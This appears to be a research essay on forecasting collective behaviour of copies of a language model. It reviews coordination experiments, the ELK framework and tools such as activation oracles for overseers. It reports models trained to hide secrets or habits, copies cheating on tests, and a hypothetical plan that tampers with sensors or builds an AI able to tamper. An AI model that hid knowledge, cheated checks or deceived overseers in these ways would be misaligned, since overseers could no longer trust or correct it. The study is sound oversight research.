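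| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

The models changed their usual answers when they had to match. Asked for any positive number, they chose 1 about 6% of the time, but when they had to match, they chose it 79% of the time. They were worse than people at giving different answers, even though they could list plenty of valid ones. When Ballestero and colleagues had copies write out a long list and pick from it at random, agreement between copies fell from 26% to 12% for the models they tested this way.

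In the main experiment, models knew only that the other player was a language model. In a follow-up, the researchers told them it was an identical copy. The models' written reasoning changed noticeably, with more mentions of copies and, when the task was to differ, more discussion of randomising. But agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points when the task was to match, and fell by only 2 when it was to differ. This suggests that models can recognise that they face a copy without making much use of the fact.

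*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that longer reasoning did not help models choose the same option. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote more elaborate arguments, then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option. Because the researchers had shuffled the options, another copy following the same rule could choose a different one.

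### Getting past a copy in the same lane

Two copies can get stuck when they fail to act differently. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) describes twelve copies travelling round a three-lane track, six in each direction. Each sees only the cells nearby and can move ahead, change lane while moving ahead, or stay put. The copies have no memory and exchange no messages, yet in several runs they sorted themselves into one-way lanes.

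When two copies meet head-on and both try to enter the same free cell, neither moves. If nothing around a blocked copy has changed, it gets the same prompt in the next round, and only a different answer can free it. When the prompt repeated, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. If those rates stayed constant, a blocked copy of Claude would take about 2 rounds on average to give a different answer, and a blocked copy of GPT about 20. Most encounters were easier because other traffic gave the two copies different views.

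Wang also offered the copies a die whose odds they could set themselves. With the die, the average number of GPT's twelve copies blocked per round fell from about three to fewer than one and a half, and the lanes sorted in one of two runs, whereas they had never sorted without it. Claude's answers already varied, and the die made its lanes settle later. Wang ran each combination of model, starting position and die only once, so the differences between runs could partly be luck.

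In another of Wang's tasks, a copy chose one of three roles and tried to avoid sharing a role with its six neighbours. Sometimes it shared its role with one neighbour, but switching to either other role would have been worse. Claude used the die to leave this position in 21 of 96 trials, while the other three models almost never did. Claude was acting on a forecast of another copy. When Wang asked for reasons in a separate test, it explained that the neighbour saw the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed, and that a random draw could break the tie.

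From such single-copy tests, Wang estimated that 81 Claude copies on a grid had a 94% chance of removing every conflict within 40 rounds, compared with at most 8% for the other models. Claude's copies removed every conflict in both runs, and the other models' copies got stuck. But Claude's explanation didn't quite fit the grid, because neighbours there never moved at the same time. The die helped by letting a copy temporarily accept a worse position.

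### Knowing the better choice and not making it

A forecaster might ask a model which choice is best and assume that its copies will make that choice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Six copies start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability p. Each copy keeps 20 if they all contribute their fair share of 20, and an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes, so contributing is better for the group only when p is above one half.

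In separate sessions, the researchers asked five models which of these two strategies had the higher payoff. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were usually right, and their answers shifted as the risk rose. But in the game, their copies paid about 20 units each whether the risk was 10% or 90%. A forecast based on their answers would have been badly wrong at low risk, while assuming an equal split at any risk above zero would have been nearly right.

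Strong risk aversion could explain why a copy pays at low risk even though it knows that paying lowers its average payoff, but not why copies of Claude Haiku and Gemini also paid about 20 units when the risk was zero. When the instructions said that only the player's own payoff mattered, these copies paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%.

A small shared habit can make a group of copies fail. Copies of Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, then almost all of them contributed nothing in the last. They withheld that last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it did not, and their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Every group that failed in this way would have succeeded if each copy had repeated its previous move.

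## What eliciting a model's latent knowledge could recover

In the disaster game, models could identify which strategy had the higher payoff, but their answers didn't predict what their copies did. The network may still have contained information about the copies' behavior that the question didn't elicit. Suppose someone built a perfect reporter, which answers any question by truthfully stating whatever the model knows. Dishonesty and badly worded questions would no longer limit its answers, but the extent of the model's knowledge about its copies still would.

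### Three classes of fact about the group

A copy may already represent some facts about the group. In the earlier bank example, copies look up what other copies last advised before telling a customer to stay or leave. Suppose the customer pastes in an article saying that 40% of AI assistants are advising people to leave. If the copy takes that figure into account in its reply, the reporter can output it.

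Other facts are *derivable*, meaning the copy could work them out from what it represents. Under the copies' rule the odds square each round, so 40% becomes 31%, then 16%, then 4%, then less than 0.2%. A copy that knows its rule and has read the article has what it needs for this calculation, but it can write a good reply without doing it. The tipping point at 50% follows from the rule alone, so the copy could derive it even without the article.

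The remaining facts are *absent*. Without the article, the copy can't tell what share of the others are advising customers to leave. It also lacks information about how many copies there are, whether they all look up the same few accounts, how much cash the bank holds, and whether a second rumour will start on Thursday. A perfect reporter could only report that the model lacks the information, or give a very wide range.

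There is no sharp line between the facts a model represents and the facts it can derive. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that records what is at each point in space but has no separate record of where the diamond is. The reporter they hope for checks every point until it finds the diamond, and they count this as translating what the predictor knows. So they allow the reporter some computation, but require the model and reporter together to take about as long to run as the original model. That limit leaves room for adding up a few numbers but not for simulating a thousand copies for ten rounds.

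Another borderline case is a conditional question, such as what the copy would advise if both of the copies it looked up had said to leave. The weights determine the answer, but the network hasn't computed it if the current conversation doesn't include those two replies. We could get the answer by running the network once more with a new context. A reporter that only reads the current internal states might miss it, and a reporter that runs the model on the new context is doing what an engineer does with a fresh session.

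A model's weights can lack some of the facts about its users. They seem to contain rough information about what people ask, so a reporter might truthfully estimate that between 2% and 20% of conversations are about money. A copy with a search tool might find a published figure, but until it searches, the reporter can't give a more precise estimate.

Some facts can be derived in principle but not in practice. Christiano and colleagues mention a person who writes a text and encrypts it. An observer who sees the encrypted version may have all the information that determines the text, but could need an exponentially long time to recover it. We wouldn't say that the observer knows the text, and a copy that has all the facts about a complicated group may face a milder version of the same problem.

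### What the 2021 report counts as knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact, though they don't define knowledge formally and they leave the final decision to human judgment. The fact must matter to the task developers trained the model on. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the fact and improve the model's performance on that task. The same feature must also explain the model's success on the particular input in question.

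The predictor's information about a tampered camera shows all these signs. Information about the future course of the copies' advice does not seem to show them, since a reply to one saver can be equally good whether or not the group is about to tip. But the three researchers say that their signs are not necessary conditions, so a model might still have information about the group's future course without showing them.

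One proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" needs an AI to predict how a person would answer a question next week if the AI took certain actions now and others later. The report calls it unclear whether this is a reasonable demand, and plausible only because an agent that plans far ahead has to consider such alternatives anyway. It similarly predicts that an AI that seeks influence will reason about the resources its future copies will acquire and use. An assistant that answers one saver and then ends the session has no such plan, so it has less reason to represent what its copies do.

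Training could give a model a reason to represent the total effect of its replies. A model that does the thousand-user exercise from Anthropic's constitution has to represent something about that effect, at least for questions that prompt the exercise. That representation may be vague. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could be aware of an adversary without being able to predict any particular move. A copy could likewise be aware that many people are asking about the bank today without having any number in mind.

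### The AI that builds another AI

The forum post *Is ELK enough?* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) asks a closely related question, whether a perfect direct translator would always reveal where the diamond is. The post came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles.

In its first example, a plan permanently feeds the sensors a false picture of an undisturbed vault. The predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond, because the cameras will never show what happens to it. An efficient predictor might then reuse its record of the real diamond to track the one in the false picture. If so, the translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault even if a thief had taken it. Asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors would expose the plan, since the predictor had to detect the tampering before it could stop tracking the real diamond.

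In the second example, the plan builds a "child AI" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child will do, only that the camera will keep showing a diamond. The post compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can predict that you will lose but not what his next move will be. The predictor might never work out whether the child tampers with the sensors, so even asking it about tampering could fail. We could instead ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with them, but the post raises the concern that other plans would need even more indirect questions.

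A commenter objected that an AI that doesn't know such a fact can't use it to betray anyone. The post's author replied that one component might choose plans while another predicts their results. The planner could then know about the betrayal even if the predictor did not, although the predictor would be "in principle able to find out if it actually needed to". The commenter preferred a design in which the planner, the predictor and the reporter share most of one network, so that the reporter could access what the planner knows. The author agreed that the examples would not really apply to that design.

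A copy can ignore the other copies because its reply to one saver doesn't depend on them, much as the predictor ignores the child AI because its forecast of the camera doesn't depend on what the child does. The copies are an easier case, though, because they are no smarter than the model that has to predict them, and the model can try out a situation in a fresh session. The claim that the model could find out if it needed to is therefore more convincing for copies, but only for facts that it can derive, and it can't work out how many savers are asking by thinking more.

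The commenter's design would not help with the bank, however, because nobody plans the bank run. In the forum example, the planner chose the plan for its result, so the information existed somewhere in the system. In the bank example, a reporter with access to every part of every copy would find 106,000 defensible pieces of advice and no intention to bring down a bank. The commenter's reassurance fails too, because the copies can cause the collapse without knowing anything about it. If copies did set out to cause harm together, at least some of them would have to represent the plan, and a reporter could be very useful.

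Indirect questions still work well. A copy that advises a customer to leave a bank may not know how many other copies are giving the same advice, but it probably knows from its training text that a bank can fail when too many customers leave at once. If an overseer asks whether the advice would do harm if every assistant gave it, a truthful reporter can say yes. This warning is useful, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

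### Asking for the pieces and adding them up outside

On the hopeful view, an overseer can work out what the copies will do together even if the model doesn't know. The overseer can ask the model, "What would you do if three of your five contacts had taken this action?", repeat the question for every other number of contacts, and use the answers to calculate the total outside the model.

Suppose each copy sees the latest advice of five others, picked at random each round. The reporter says that the copy advises leaving with probability 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.80, 0.95 or 0.98, depending on whether none, one, two, three, four or all five of them did so. Call these numbers p₀ to p₅. In a very large group where a share x advises leaving, the share in the next round is

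Σ C(5, m) x^m (1 − x)^(5 − m) p_m,

where m runs from 0 to 5 and C(5, m) counts the ways to choose m contacts out of five. The tipping point is 50%. From a higher starting share, the group ends up at about 98%, and from a lower one at about 2%. Six answers about a single copy are thus enough to predict how the group behaves from any starting point.

An overseer could also use a reporter to learn things that are hard to find by running fresh sessions. If the model represents the probability of a rare act, the overseer could get that probability without waiting for the act to occur. The reporter could also identify which details of a context affect the model's choice. In Vaid's teams, one sentence about accepting code that passed the tests made cheating much more common. An engineer has to suspect such a sentence before testing it, but an overseer could ask the reporter what in the instructions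 makes cheating more likely.

A skeptic would say that the forecast depends mostly on data from outside the model. With the same six answers, the forecast is 2% if the group starts at 45% and 98% if it starts at 55%. The developer's records supply both the starting share and the fact that each copy sees five others. An engineer can also measure the six probabilities in fresh sessions, without any reporter.

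A truthful answer can also be wrong, because a reporter passes on the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Suppose the model believes that it would follow three of its five contacts with probability 0.6, when the true figure is 0.8. This error moves the calculated tipping point from 50% to about 65%. If 60% of the copies start out advising customers to leave, the forecast is that almost none will end up doing so, when almost all will. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models often have such mistaken beliefs about themselves.

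The most serious danger is that honest reports could mislead an overseer. A copy that reviews its own advice to one saver may find nothing wrong, and a million copies may report the same. The overseer could mistake these reports for a million pieces of evidence that the bank is safe, even though each covers only one conversation.

A reporter that solves the problem Christiano and colleagues pose could still answer "no" when the model has no information. They require that the reporter never give an answer that the model clearly knows to be worse than another. If the model has no information about whether the bank will fail, both "yes" and "no" meet that requirement. For questions about a group, overseers would need a stricter reporter that distinguishes "no" from "the model has no information about this".

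Every forecaster needs the outside data that the doubtful view calls essential, including one who uses fresh sessions. The case for a reporter therefore depends on whether it can supply the conditional probabilities more accurately or with less effort than measurement can. That seems unlikely for common acts in situations that an engineer can write down. A reporter is more useful for rare acts and for details that nobody has thought to test.

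### What current methods recover

Most work on extracting hidden knowledge has dealt with facts that researchers put into a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, and another gave advice suited to women while claiming not to know the user's gender. The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Methods that read internal states also helped, but less.

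An *activation oracle* is a more general tool for reading internal states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to read the internal activity of the original, or of a retrained version, and answer questions about it in plain language. Their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that read internal states. It could also often identify the subject, such as risky investments, on which further training had taught a model to give bad advice. This is a fact about the model's conduct, but a broad one that had been trained in recently.

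An activation oracle's failure to report something is weak evidence that it is absent from the model's activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what is present in that activity from what an oracle can put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. A later project, *building better activation oracles*, made the oracles easier to use but, by its own account, only marginally more capable.

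A method may also extract something other than knowledge. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that methods that search a network for knowledge without labelled examples found whatever feature was most prominent. They expect it to remain hard for such methods to tell a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. A reporter trained to forecast copies could similarly describe the model's idea of a typical AI assistant instead of the model's own policy.

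In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit. They trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these versions describe its habit. They then tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling habit. An AI investigator with the adapter found the habit 59% of the time, with ten guesses per model, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

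The adapter was less effective on habits that were already in the original model. It correctly described two habits in 22% and 26% of answers when researchers had added them later, but in 8% and 10% when they had been in the model from the start. It also tended to attribute habits from its training examples to models that didn't have them. These results matter for the bank because the relevant habits come from the model's ordinary training. In another test, the adapter revealed 16 of a model's 52 implanted habits but never the hidden aim that connected them.

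An accurate forecast requires probabilities as well as descriptions. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report quantities inside their own networks, including the probability they had given to the next word at a given point in a conversation. An observer with access to the network can check these reports exactly. However, the reports cover text the model has already processed, and forecasting a group's behavior requires probabilities for contexts the model has not yet processed.

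*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to this. It gives a Qwen model an additional role, the observer, which uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it. In part of the training, the observer had to state how likely the assistant was to behave in a certain way after an edit to the prompt. The hopeful view depends on these conditional probabilities. The observer earned more reward the closer its answer was to the measured rate.

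In the main tests, however, the observer judged finished conversations, for example whether the assistant had lied or cheated. The score was the probability of ranking a random conversation with the behaviour above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer scored 0.907, an outside model that read the same conversations scored 0.828, and asking the assistant directly scored 0.776. Two larger models that had the observer's training data but not its weights scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both came from other model families, so the observer's greater resemblance to the assistant could explain some of the difference. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer did no better than an outside model.

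The most direct test of predicting what a model would do is *Would this change your answer?*, in which Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI analyst whether a certain edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The analyst could read the conversation and use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including activation oracles. None of the tools improved its predictions. The overall result was the same with two other analyst models and after an overnight search for better ways of using the tools.

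The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour. But one tool, which describes internal activity in words, explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases where the edit affected the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do well on implanted secrets because a secret word stands out by appearing nowhere in the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually a detail that is already there. Forecasting what a group of copies will do requires knowing how the model responds to such details, for example to a file that lists a teammate's cheat as accepted.

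Researchers have therefore tested whether some of these methods can reveal how a model behaves. The methods work best when researchers have recently trained a distinctive habit into the model, and worst at showing how an ordinary model responds to a change in its situation. None of these studies tested a reporter on what a group of copies does.

### A test with sealed forecasts

The test would compare forecasts of how real groups of copies behave. Researchers could set up a few hundred small groups of copies of an open-weight model, each with a different task. In some groups, the copies would give advice after seeing what others had advised. In others, they would share posts or solve problems using a shared file. Before each run, several forecasters would state the probability that more than half of the copies end up doing a certain thing. All the forecasters would be told the number of copies,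 their full starting contexts and which copies can see which others.

| Forecaster | What it can use besides the briefing |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The internal states of one copy |
| Plain questioning | The same model's answers in words |
| Outside analyst | Nothing, but it is a different model of similar ability |
| Twin's reporter | The internal states of a similar model with separate training |
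| Engineer | Fresh sessions of single copies, but no groups |

All the forecasters have the same outside data, so those data can't explain why one does better than another. A second round would omit the group facts from the briefing to show how much each forecast depends on them. The reporter's training must not include group outcomes, or it could learn to predict them as any outsider would. Researchers would also have to hide the forecasts from the copies, which might otherwise act on them.

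Each forecaster would first forecast the group's outcome directly, without reasoning in writing. It would then give the probability of the act in each situation a copy might meet, and the same program would turn every forecaster's list into a group forecast. Some starting contexts should contain an ordinary-looking detail that strongly affects the model, such as the sentence in Vaid's team instructions. The analyst could easily overlook such a detail, so these contexts could show how useful a good reporter is.

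The score would be the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the group tips and 0 if it doesn't. Even a perfect forecaster would not score zero, because identical groups can end differently. If a group tips in 70% of runs, the best possible forecast is 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.21. Running each group several times would show how close each forecaster came to the best possible score.

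The test's statistical power depends on the number of groups, since the copies within a group influence one another. Suppose the reporter's squared error is 0.05 lower than the analyst's on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across groups. The researchers would need about 125 groups for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

If the reporter's direct forecasts beat those of the analyst and the twin's reporter, the model probably represented something about the group's outcome that came from knowledge of itself. If the reporter beat them only with its list of probabilities, the model would know its policy without having worked out the consequences. If the twin's reporter did equally well, general knowledge of similar models would be enough to explain the success. And if the engineer beat the reporter even in the groups with a hidden detail, overseers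 would do better to run fresh sessions.
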